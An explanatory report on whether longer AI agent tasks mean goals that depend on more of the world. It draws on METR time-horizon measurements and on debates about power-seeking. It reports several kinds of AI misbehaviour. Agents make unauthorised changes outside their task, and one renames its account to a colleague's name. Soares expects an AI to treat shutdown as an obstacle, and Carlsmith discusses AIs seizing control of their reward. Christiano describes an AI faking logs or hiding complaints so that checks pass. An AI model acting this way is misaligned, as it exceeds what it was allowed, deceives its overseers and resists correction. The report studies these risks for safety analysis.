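# Whether longer AI agent tasks mean wider causal footprints

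## What task length and causal footprint mean

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools such as a code editor, a web browser or an email account to work through a task in many steps. The tasks that agents can finish have been getting longer. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, timed skilled people on software tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*). They measured a task's length by how long it took people, and found that the length at which the best models succeed half the time had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

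That trend now figures in an older debate about whether a sufficiently advanced AI would seek power. Many researchers fear it would try to gain money, computing power and influence, because these help with almost any goal. The argument usually starts from a particular kind of goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) is mostly about "broadly-scoped goals", which apply to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in an essay on when an AI would seek power, says it must care about consequences far enough ahead to have time to gain the power and use it. An agent with ten minutes left on a coding task may have no time to profit from extra computing power, even if it could hack its way to some, while an agent whose job is to help a company grow over five years has plenty of time.

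Rising task length can look like a sign that goals of this kind are coming. *Loss of control*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, presents a chart of growing task lengths and argues that longer tasks require longer and more complex plans, so AI systems will in this sense have long-term goals. *The Problem*, a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), makes the stronger claim that problem-solving over a long time horizon is "essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behavior".

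Longer AI agent tasks may have wider causal footprints, but a job can take a person all day and depend on almost nothing outside one folder of files, while a ten-minute job can depend on what thousands of strangers do next week. Whether agents' tasks are getting longer is a separate question from whether agents are coming to pursue goals that depend on more of the world, though the usual vocabulary doesn't distinguish the two questions.

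### Task length, run length and outcome delay

Suppose a company asks an agent to design an advertising campaign for a budgeting app, a task that would take a skilled marketer eight hours. The agent delivers the plan, copy and images after 40 minutes. Staff launch the campaign the next morning, and 90 days later the company counts the new sign-ups.

The *task length* here is eight hours, the time a skilled human needs to complete the task, however long the AI takes. The *run length* is forty minutes, the clock time the agent works without a human stepping in. The *outcome delay* is a little over 90 days, the time between the agent's work and when anyone can judge whether it succeeded.

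An agent's "time horizon" is the task length at which it succeeds at some stated rate. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace with a 50% success rate. People often mistake task length for run length, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of current measurements, explains that a time horizon is not how long an agent can act on its own. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

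METR's definition counts only serial work, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them side by side. The steps of a long task depend on one another, as when an engineer debugs a complicated system and each fix uncovers a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier fixes. A task's measured length also depends on which human does it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues in METR's own code as the people who maintained it.

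Researchers now study run length directly. *AgentTime* (2026) measures whether an agent can forecast how long a task will take, estimate how long a finished run took, and work for a requested duration. Outcome delay gets less attention, probably because most benchmarks score a run as soon as the agent stops.

### A working definition of the causal footprint

None of these durations measures how much of the world a goal depends on. There is no settled term for this, so the following definition is this report's own. A variable belongs to the *causal footprint* of a goal if changing that variable, with everything the agent does held fixed, can change whether the goal is achieved.

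In symbols, let *a* be the agent's actions and *e* the background circumstances. Let *S*(*a*, *x*, *e*) equal 1 if the goal succeeds when the variable *X* has the value *x*, and 0 if it fails. Then *X* belongs to the footprint if *S*(*a*, *x*, *e*) ≠ *S*(*a*, *x′*, *e*) for some *e* and some two values *x* and *x′*.

The formal study of incentives has similar concepts. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) represents a decision problem as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with one node for the agent's decision and another for its utility, the quantity it is trying to maximise. A variable has "value of control" if the agent could do better by setting it at will. This is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the variable to utility after observations that are no use to the decision are removed. The paper also defines a narrower concept, the "instrumental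 control incentive", for variables that the agent can use as a tool. This requires a chain of arrows from the decision through the variable to utility.

In their example, a system picks posts to show a user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect the user's later opinions, which affect clicks, so the system has an incentive to shift those opinions. The user's original opinions also affect clicks, but the posts can't change them. Both the original and later opinions belong to the causal footprint. The system's internal model of the user's opinions has value of control but is not in the footprint, because it affects clicks only through the choice of posts, which the definition holds fixed.

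The agent could influence only some of the things in its causal footprint, and only those give it anything to gain by interfering. In a campaign for an app, for example, the agent could influence the public's opinion of the app but not the season.

Holding the agent's actions fixed leaves out anything that affects the result only by affecting the agent, such as the computing power it runs on or whether someone switches it off halfway. Carlsmith's ten-minute coder might find extra computing power useful, even though the same code would get the same result when checked. An agent with a narrow footprint may therefore still have a use for things outside its workspace.

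The phrase "can change" also has to be read narrowly, since an earthquake can interrupt any test. In practice, it makes sense to count only the variables whose ordinary variation could change the verdict. Even then, the footprint lists variables without weighting them. The graphs have the same limitation. Everitt and colleagues note that their results do not help in comparing the strength of different incentives.

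The agent's goal may also differ from the company's. The company wants sign-ups, but training may have left the agent aiming at something narrower, such as a plan that looks impressive to whoever opens the file, or at something wider that nobody asked for. The rule for judging a task shows the task's footprint, but finding the footprint of the agent's own goal requires watching which outcomes the agent keeps steering towards when circumstances change, and the evidence for that is much more limited.

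### Two jobs of eight hours

One task in METR's collection is to speed up a Python program that tests trading strategies on past data. The agent has to write custom code for a graphics processor, keep all of the program's functionality, and aim to make it thirty times faster. This takes people about eight hours. Kwa and colleagues score all their tasks automatically, and the check for this one might be a timing test plus a comparison of outputs.

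Once the agent has finished, success depends on little more than the files in the workspace, the machine that runs the test, the input data, the outputs that the new version must reproduce, and the required speed. Although the program is about trading, the result would not change if the market crashed during the test or if a trading firm decided never to use the program.

The campaign takes a person just as long, but it is hard to list everything its result depends on. Sign-ups after 90 days depend on whether the staff launch the campaign as designed, what the advertising platform charges and which adverts it rejects, whether the sign-up page works on older phones, what rival apps cost that quarter, whether a newspaper reports a data leak at the company, the state of household finances, and how the company tells a new customer from an old one with a new email address. Most of all, they depend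 on the choices of many people who have never heard of the agent.

The difference comes from how each job is judged. If the campaign were judged that afternoon by an automatic check for the right number of adverts, correct image sizes and no forbidden words, it would still be eight hours of work, but its footprint would no longer include the customers. The faster program's footprint would grow to include colleagues, budgets and markets if the program were judged by whether a trading firm still used it a year later.

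Everitt and colleagues propose a change of the first sort for their system of posts and clicks. The designers could reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts, instead of for real clicks. Changing the user's opinions would then no longer affect the reward, so the system would have no incentive to change them. This works only if the model predicts what the user would have clicked if earlier posts had not influenced them.

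A *closed task* is judged by checks inside a fixed workspace, and an *outcome-judged task* is judged by later events outside it. Either kind can be short or long. The closed examples in the table come from Kwa and colleagues, and the outcome-judged ones are invented.

| | Closed task | Outcome-judged task |
|---|---|---|
| **Short** | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes). An automatic check gives the verdict. | Write the subject line of a newsletter (10 minutes). The share of readers who open it within two days gives the verdict. |
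| **Long** | Make a program for testing trading strategies thirty times faster (8 hours). A timing test gives the verdict. | Design an advertising campaign (8 hours). The number of sign-ups after 90 days gives the verdict. |

As an agent's tasks get longer, it moves down the table. The worry about power-seeking is mostly about agents moving to the right, toward wider causal footprints, and particularly about the bottom right-hand cell.

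The border between the columns is not sharp, because outcome-judged tasks can have small footprints. If a manager approves the campaign, the verdict comes from outside the workspace but depends on little besides that person's taste and mood. A long outcome delay doesn't imply a wide footprint either. A simulation that runs for 90 days on an isolated computer depends on hardly anything, while a bid in a live auction succeeds or fails within seconds, depending on what strangers do. 80,000 Hours draws a similar line between narrow task-based goals and broad, open-ended ones. It calls that line blurry because a highly capable system might take up broader goals to do better on a narrow task.

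### Outside effects

The footprint covers how the world affects the agent's success. *Outside effects* are influence in the other direction, the changes that an agent makes beyond its workspace, such as messages, payments or altered accounts. An agent can cause many outside effects while pursuing a goal that depends on none of them.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) presents a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a condition for success and a separate list of the changes the user has authorised. In one type of task, a customer has written about an outage and the user asks the agent to reply. The company's internal system has a linked ticket. Some agents send the reply and also comment on the ticket, although nobody asked them to and the comment has no effect on whether the reply is sent.

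Across 2,211 runs by 11 models, 12.8% of the runs that met the goal also included an unauthorised change. The rate falls to 4.1% without the ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first and the success condition is empty. About half of the runs with an unauthorised change produced one that someone outside the company could see. A test that checks only whether the agent met the goal would miss these changes.

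The reverse is also common. An agent that writes an election forecast into a file changes nothing outside its workspace, but whether the forecast is right depends on millions of voters. The campaign is similar if the agent only drafts it and the staff launch it. If the agent buys the advertising space itself, it has many more outside effects, but the footprint stays roughly the same.

Outside effects are also what clock time measures worst in a long run. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how agent runs fail, divides the length of a run into seven components: loop iterations, tool calls, tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), clock time, external mutations (changes to systems outside the agent), participating agents and sessions. These components can diverge widely. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent operates a simulated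 vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens although the decisions are simple.

Wang and colleagues' running example comes from a simulated software company. The agent has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where a code repository is, then copy the repository and start a server. Logged into the company chat as an administrator, it changes its own account name to "Alex Turner", sends its question to a different colleague, and waits. Over 98 actions and 22 minutes, the agent makes only two changes outside itself, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person. They regard those two changes as what matters. The account's old name was never restored, and restoring it would not have copied the repository.

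An agent may take many actions only because it keeps failing. Wang and colleagues distinguish the horizon a task requires from the horizon a run realises, since repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) similarly defines a task's "intrinsic horizon" as the smallest number of effective actions that would complete it. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, also treats "long-horizon" as a property of the task, based on how many decisions it requires in sequence. By either paper's definition, the errand in the simulated company was short. For 81 of its turns, the agent only reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

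## Arguments for and against a link between length and footprint

The case for expecting longer tasks to bring wider causal footprints rests on four premises.

1. A longer task takes more steps.
2. An agent that takes more steps meets more obstacles.
3. The obstacles come from the wider world.
4. The agent overcomes them by steering the parts of the world they come from.

If all four are true, an agent that can finish month-long tasks must be good at steering a fair amount of the world, and its success will depend on doing so.

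Nate Soares of MIRI has made an argument of this kind. When he wrote, AI systems were still poor at long projects and didn't seem to want much, and he claims that these are more or less the same fact. He uses "want" in a behaviourist sense, in which a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, regardless of what happens inside it. People wouldn't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples.

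Soares argues that long projects require this sort of wanting because nobody can write out the whole plan beforehand. A fixed plan for a series of biology experiments would need a branch for every possible result, and its author would have to work out in advance what each surprise implied. It is much easier to send a biologist, who only has to interpret the results that come in. An AI doing the biologist's job must likewise adjust its plan after each surprise so that it still reaches its target, and Soares expects it to treat people who try to shut it down as one more obstacle. He also doubts that the target will be the one its developers chose. He compares this to evolution, which selected our ancestors for leaving descendants but produced people who like good meals and invented birth control.

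### More steps and more obstacles

Longer tasks usually take more steps, but the time a person would need is only a rough guide to how many steps a model takes. A lawyer may need a day to read a stack of contracts that a model can read in one step.

More steps also give more chances for something to go wrong. If an agent has a 1% chance at each step of hitting a problem it can't get past, it will finish about 37% of 100-step tasks and less than 1% of 500-step tasks. To finish half of its 500-step tasks, it would have to cut the chance at each step to about 0.14%.

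An AI agent could become able to complete longer tasks by getting better at recovering from trouble, which is the ability Soares has in mind, or by making fewer mistakes. A bookkeeper who never mistypes a figure can get through a long ledger without being especially persistent. Rising task length is therefore weaker evidence of persistence than Soares's argument suggests, although on hard tasks some trouble is unavoidable and an agent that can't recover won't get far.

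### Where the obstacles come from

The premise that obstacles come from the wider world is much weaker. Soares describes long-horizon tasks as manoeuvring the complicated real world into some tricky state, and for those tasks the premise is true by definition. But one of his examples is writing a long series of books with lots of foreshadowing, where most of the obstacles are in the manuscript, such as a revelation in the fifth book that contradicts a conversation in the first.

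*Consequentialist cognition*, an article in the online AI alignment encyclopedia Arbital, compares a chess program with a person. The program searches far ahead but picks moves only for their consequences on the board. A person can also see that a good move wins a game, which wins a tournament, which brings prize money that can pay for a rental car to drive to the supermarket for milk. The game is equally long for both, but the person's goal depends on more of the world because the person wants milk.

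In a workspace that is both sealed and static, nothing changes unless the agent changes it, whereas in chess an opponent also makes moves. The agent may still run into many surprises, such as a bug that only shows up after six others are fixed, but all of them were in the folder from the start.

Such a task can be enormous. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and in 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute posed the question of whether their solutions can break down as one of its Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026, as Quanta Magazine reported, OpenAI mathematicians announced that about 10,000 AI agents under their direction had found that solutions can break down in this way: a fluid that starts out smooth and at rest, pushed by a smooth outside force, can develop a singularity in a finite time, meaning that its speed becomes infinite.

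According to OpenAI figures quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the agents reached their result about 88 hours after the first one started, having sent 2.7 million messages and written roughly 130 billion tokens. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, spent 17 more hours putting the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If all 10,000 agents had run the whole time, they would have done about a century of work in total. That total isn't a task length, but the job was very large.

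The success of OpenAI's Navier-Stokes proof depended on almost nothing outside it. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can check a Lean proof by machine, so nobody has to take the company's word for the mathematics. Once the agents had written the proof, the verdict depended on the proof itself, the checking program, and whether the statement in Lean matched the official problem, not on whether mathematicians approved.

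Getting credit for the proof has a far wider footprint than producing it, though the same 88 hours of work could have served either goal. If the goal had been the prize, or recognition as the first to solve the problem, success would have depended on what rivals had written and when, what a committee decided, and what other mathematicians thought was fair. OpenAI started on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and Axios describes a dispute over whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools on unpublished discoveries. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

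A very long task can therefore have a very narrow footprint. The example is weaker evidence against Soares's point about persistence, since work that involved 2.7 million messages probably didn't follow a plan written in advance. The agents probably kept returning to their target, a theorem, after setbacks. The example also doesn't show that agents on closed tasks have no use for the outside world, since agents with less computing power would have had a reason to want more.

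Speed also weakens the link. An AI may do a month of human work in a few hours, which leaves less time for outside events to disrupt it. Suppose such events, like a colleague changing the requirements or a supplier raising a price, disrupt a project once every eight hours on average. A person who works on it for 160 hours will face about 20 disruptions, while an agent that finishes in four hours will face an average of 0.5. In general, an agent that works *s* times as fast faces 1/*s* as many outside disruptions. Speed doesn't help with obstacles that were there at the start, or with anything that happens during the outcome delay, such as the 90 days of waiting for sign-ups to the budgeting app.

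### Getting past an obstacle without steering the world

When an obstacle does come from outside, changing it is only one option. If a web service goes down, an agent that needs it can wait, work from a saved copy, switch to another service, or tell the user, all without changing the service itself. It could also hack into the service and restart it, which is the sort of steering people worry about.

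An agent's incentive to steer depends on how its task is judged. If the task is done when files pass a test, a workaround is usually enough, but an agent that needs strangers to buy something has to influence them or fail. The premise about steering is therefore strongest for tasks that already had a wide footprint, regardless of their length.

### Ability, requirement and possession

People who write about long tasks often conflate three claims: that an agent *can* handle goals that depend on much of the world, that its task *requires* it to pursue such a goal, and that it *has* such a goal. An agent capable of running a company for a year might be assigned only to fix spreadsheets. Or it might run the company well while caring only about what its supervisor thinks of each decision.

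Richard Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023) is about ability. Ngo calls a system a "*t*-AGI" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts, but not the system, are limited to time *t*. A one-hour AGI would beat them at exams and short articles, and a one-day AGI at negotiating business deals and developing new apps. A one-month AGI would beat them at carrying out medium-term plans, such as founding a startup, and at large software projects, such as writing a new operating system.

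On this account, a month-long horizon covers founding a company, but largely because of how Ngo defines the horizon. A system counts as a one-month AGI only if it is good at most month-long tasks, both closed and open, so one that could write an operating system but not found a company wouldn't qualify. A month-long time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't make a system a one-month AGI, unless skill at open tasks grows together with skill at closed ones.

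A reader of Ngo's *Clarifying and predicting AGI* objected that a person might spend a month summarising a 10,000-page book or designing a new kind of lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers, but that the book would be far easier for AI. Ngo agreed that AI won't master all one-month tasks at once, but he expects it to master them closer together than people would otherwise think. He also predicted that by the end of 2025 AI would beat any human at writing effective plans for the real world, while the best humans would still be better at sticking to a plan for several days. He added that writing plans doesn't get anyone very far, because the best ones are often of the form "try X, see what happens, iterate".

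Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend, does not require long-term goals. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might behave well in training in order to gain power later, he argues that AIs could write papers under supervision, run experiments, look for bugs and test security, all over fairly short periods.

He extends the point with an imaginary case. Someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but has no idea how. An AI suggests a plan, and then a next step whenever circumstances change. It cares only about the reward it gets for each suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If the person can recognise good suggestions, even ones they couldn't have come up with, the AI's best strategy is to make suggestions that really do lead towards a billion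 dollars. The project influences a good deal of the world for more than a year, but the AI's own goal depends on how one person judges its next suggestion.

Carlsmith gives several reasons for doubt. Much depends on the person being able to tell good suggestions from bad ones, and some tasks may be too hard for people to check. Developers may not have enough control over an AI's goals to keep them short-term, and someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one. Training an AI to pursue long-term goals directly might also work better. He expects strong pressure to do so, because people want things like a profitable year for their company. Even ordinary safety training pushes a little in this direction, because developers want a model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for a decade.

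The remaining claim, that an agent has a far-reaching goal of its own, matters most for power-seeking and is the hardest to infer from task length. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected that Soares's use of "want" blurs wanting with ability. If someone asks a language model to achieve X, it will suggest ways around any obstacles, so by Soares's definition it already wants X. But the user can make it want Y instead by changing the prompt, and the usual arguments about AI risk depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants or to test for it. Defenders of Soares replied that an AI still wants something even if people can see and control what it wants, and that how long people will be able to do either is a separate question.

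Christiano expects more powerful systems to want things. He thinks a system that earns high reward in many situations is likely to want the reward, or something that reliably goes along with it. In his view, this becomes more likely as systems become more generally competent, and has little to do with long tasks.

### Training on long episodes and on short ones

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith asks how the length of training affects an AI's goals, specifically those that reach beyond the "episode", the period whose results determine how training adjusts the AI.

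Suppose developers train an AI on month-long episodes, adjusting it according to what its actions led to in that time. As with five-minute episodes, this directly punishes the AI for ignoring consequences within the episode, but puts no direct pressure on it to care about anything later. A month is still very different from a trillion years, as Carlsmith says, and no training process on Earth can punish an AI for neglecting distant galaxies in the year five trillion. If anything, training would penalise an AI that sacrificed reward within the episode for the sake of those galaxies.

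He still suspects that longer episodes make goals beyond the episode somewhat more likely. An AI trained on them will be more used to thinking about the distant effects of its actions and will know more about them. He also has a hunch that an AI used to caring about a month is more likely to end up caring about the indefinite future than one used to caring about five minutes, though he says he isn't sure how to justify this. A month is also long enough to cause trouble by itself, because an AI that only wants reward within the month would have a reason to join any attempt to seize control of the reward process that could bring it reward before the month ends.

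Long episodes also make training slow. To train an AI on a company's annual profit, developers would have to wait a year for each of the many results they need. They could instead reward it early, for actions that look likely to raise profits later. If this works, the AI comes to care about profits, and the length of the episode doesn't limit how far ahead it looks. If it doesn't work, the AI may learn to care about impressing whoever judges its actions. The first goal depends on customers, competitors and interest rates, while the second depends mainly on one assessor's opinion. AIs with these different goals might still behave identically throughout training.

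Judging actions early also makes it harder to tell one long-term goal from another. An assessor may foresee that an AI's decisions will probably make the company successful in three years, but not whether they will also seriously harm other people. Training would then give the same reward to an AI that wants success regardless of the harm and to one that has some scruples. Carlsmith thinks this raises the risk of accidentally instilling a dangerous goal.

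His analysis is about time, though, not footprint. An AI that trained for a month inside a sealed simulation would get plenty of practice at looking ahead without ever dealing with customers.

### Whether developers can keep horizons short

If the danger comes from long-term goals, developers could try to build powerful AIs without them. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman argued for this in 2022 in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They say humanity can lose control only if two things are true: some powerful AI has long-term goals, and in several key fields no AI without such goals is powerful. If the second condition fails, people will have powerful AIs with short-term goals on their own side.

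Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman ask the reader to imagine two firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers, the other run entirely by AI. They doubt that the second would have much of an advantage, because the world becomes less predictable the further ahead anyone looks, and extra intelligence therefore brings diminishing returns. Sophisticated weather models, similarly, stop doing much better than simple ones after a few weeks. They also cite Swedish army tests, in which future heads of large companies scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average and future doctors about 1.2. They argue that the heads of companies would have the exceptional scores if long-term strategy depended mainly on processing information.

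Barak and Edelman define "long-term" partly by width. Long-term goals, in their sense, require planning over large scales of time, complexity and number of agents. Short-term work is work that people can evaluate on its own merits, like software or the design of a bridge. But they also count choosing stocks to maximise next week's return as a short-term goal, and that goal has a wide footprint because it depends on every other trader and on the week's news. An AI restricted to goals of under a week could still gain a lot from influencing other people.

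Some critics dispute the claim that planning further ahead stops being useful beyond some point. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that the claim rests on a misuse of chaos theory. Chaos can wipe out the effects of small differences in a system that keeps returning to the same range of states, but wealth and technology can grow for a very long time, so an AI better at accumulating them could keep its advantage. Christiano thought the Swedish test data showed very little, because success in business also depends on experience and on abilities the tests don't measure.

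Competition is a more practical problem. A commenter on the Alignment Forum version of *AI will change the world but won't take it over* suggested that AIs trained for long-term goals might be only slightly more powerful than the rest, as if they had 50% more computing power, and that this would be enough for almost everyone to use them. The commenter added that a company that cares about safety and builds AIs with the longest horizon it considers safe may end up acting exactly as a profit-seeking company would. If the manageable horizon keeps growing, both will keep building AIs with longer horizons. The commenter proposed that researchers instead pick a long task and try to solve it using only systems that train on shorter ones.

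Barak and Edelman replied that training gets harder as horizons grow. If each step can lead to a dead end, the useful signal from a long task shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. The most economical horizon might therefore stay far short of what an AI would need to take over the world. They wrote this when reinforcement learning (training by reward) had had little success outside games. Agents now finish much longer tasks, so the economical horizon has already lengthened, at least for tasks that a computer can check.

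Christiano described a way for horizons to lengthen even if every task stays short. Suppose a company trains an AI to write code and rewards it according to how the code performs and what users say in the first hour. The AI may learn to fake the logs or hide complaints. When the company finds out weeks later, it labels those cases as failures and trains on them. The AI might then learn to stop tampering, or to tamper only in ways that nobody will discover later. In the second case it has acquired a long-term goal, although the company only wanted good code. Its footprint has also grown, because success now depends on what users, auditors and managers find out. Christiano put the chance that this sort of tampering becomes a significant problem under current methods at 40%, which he called a wild guess.

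Edelman answered that this would require companies to ignore a danger that hurts them directly. He argued that an AI that fakes its results is more like a dishonest employee, whom companies make an effort to avoid hiring, than like pollution, which mostly harms other people. Christiano agreed that tampering would cause the AI's users some annoyance, but he thought companies could often remove the visible problem with a little more training, without fixing its cause.

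Another exchange under the essay was about whether short-term AIs are possible once systems become very capable. One commenter argued that nobody knows how to tell a superintelligent AI to do one thing, do nothing else, and then stop. Another replied that developers seemed to know how to build *only* systems like that, which did a single well-defined job within a fixed amount of computing time and kept no memory afterwards. The first commenter answered that this was because the systems were not yet general enough. Since then, 10,000 agents have worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours and sent each other millions of messages. They were still doing a single well-defined job, but the work was very different from a quick computation that leaves no memory behind.

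## How long and how contained the benchmark tasks are

Most of the evidence that agents can finish longer tasks comes from METR's time horizons, which have grown quickly. Other people who reanalysed the data also found this growth. But a computer can mark almost all of the underlying tasks by checking only a fixed workspace, so the measurements are good evidence about task length but tell us hardly anything about causal footprints.

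### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues began with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person at most half a minute, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password. Another 97 take between a minute and 30 hours and come from software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The other seven are eight-hour machine learning research problems.

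METR first measured how long the tasks take people. For all but the shortest tasks, it used outside professionals, who worked in the same software environment as the agents. It recorded their screens to prevent cheating and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. For the research problems, people instead had a fixed eight hours, and their average score became the pass mark. People made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours, but METR's researchers still had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

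The agents then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted every run as a success or a failure. To turn these results into a time horizon, it fitted a curve to each agent's record:

*p* = σ(*β*(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ is the logistic function, σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a probability. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel and *p* is 50%. METR picks the *h* and *β* that best fit the agent's results.

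Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a *β* of 1. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). On a 32-hour task, the agent's chance of success is 8/(8 + 32), or 20%. On a two-hour task it is 8/(8 + 2), or 80%, so this agent's 80% horizon is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that real agents' 50% horizons were four to six times as long as their 80% horizons, which corresponds to a *β* between about 0.8 and 1.

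A 50% success rate at a given task length is an average, and a model's success rate on individual tasks of that length can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must explain why it always completes some of these tasks and never completes others.

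### From two seconds to a working week

In Kwa and colleagues' 2025 paper, the horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The horizon had doubled every 207 days on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also compares why older and newer models failed. Repeating an action that had already failed accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by the later model o1. Half of o1's failures came from giving up early, which included submitting work without checking it. This is some support for Soares's view that longer tasks require persistence, though the models had also become better at reasoning and using tools, and o1 was failing at harder tasks. The obstacles were all inside the workspace. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly tried to edit a Python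 file, introduced duplicated code and indentation errors, and finally rewrote the file from scratch.

According to *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025), the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had thought that much more reinforcement learning might bring eight-hour horizons by August 2025, but it did not.

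In January 2026 METR revised its task suite, adding longer tasks and removing some flawed ones. On the new suite, the horizon had doubled about every 130 days since 2023. In *yrimon's shortform*, the forum commenter yrimon read the change on the graph as a drop in doubling time from about 212 days to 128. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of computing spending and could no longer expand so fast.

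By February 2026, METR was running short of long enough tasks. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report*, most tasks in the original calculation had taken contractors eight hours or less. That month Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours according to the article *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). The suite had only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. METR can't estimate an agent's horizon unless the agent fails enough tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

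*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), a larger update from METR, includes tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is still about tenfold growth a year, so the predicted slowdown had not happened.

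In its 9 November summary of tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called the model "a substantial step above" the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this mostly on one machine-learning task and on what Anthropic had told it, and the summary does not express the improvement in hours.

### How far to trust the numbers

In METR's formula, every doubling of a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. They replaced the formula's straight line with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data. They let the curve rise or stay flat but never fall, and used the same curve for every AI model.

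The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, which means half-hour tasks were hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute ones. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although METR's chart shows both as the same tenfold jump.

This mainly affects older models, such as GPT-4, which has a horizon of about four minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's approach did, and much of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's underlying ability score, rescaled to fit METR's chart, the points were almost identical to METR's.

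Their warning about longer tasks matters more now. The longest tasks in the suite they analysed are about 30 hours long, and difficulty may not keep rising steadily beyond that. If 40-hour tasks turn out to be about as hard for AI as 200-hour ones, time horizons could rise sharply after a small improvement in the models. If difficulty suddenly rises, time horizons could stall even as models keep improving.

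The human completion times may also be a problem, because METR treats each task's length as exact even though it may rest on a handful of attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks in the revised suite and used an expert's estimate instead. In November 2026, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. The time horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

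The horizons were much less stable. If METR's timings were off by as much as people typically differ in working speed, all the horizons would shift up or down by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 12 hours could be about 5 hours or about 28. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, though, an error of that size would change the date when agents reach a given horizon by only about four months.

METR averages only the times of successful attempts, so a task that most people fail and a few finish in two hours counts as a two-hour task. Including the failures raised ErnestScribbler's horizons by 28–47%. Kwa and colleagues had already warned that they might be underestimating the length of their longest tasks for this reason, since people often failed at more than half of them.

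METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, a bias that ErnestScribbler couldn't test and that might change the doubling time. If so, the long tasks look shorter than they would for an average professional, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows.

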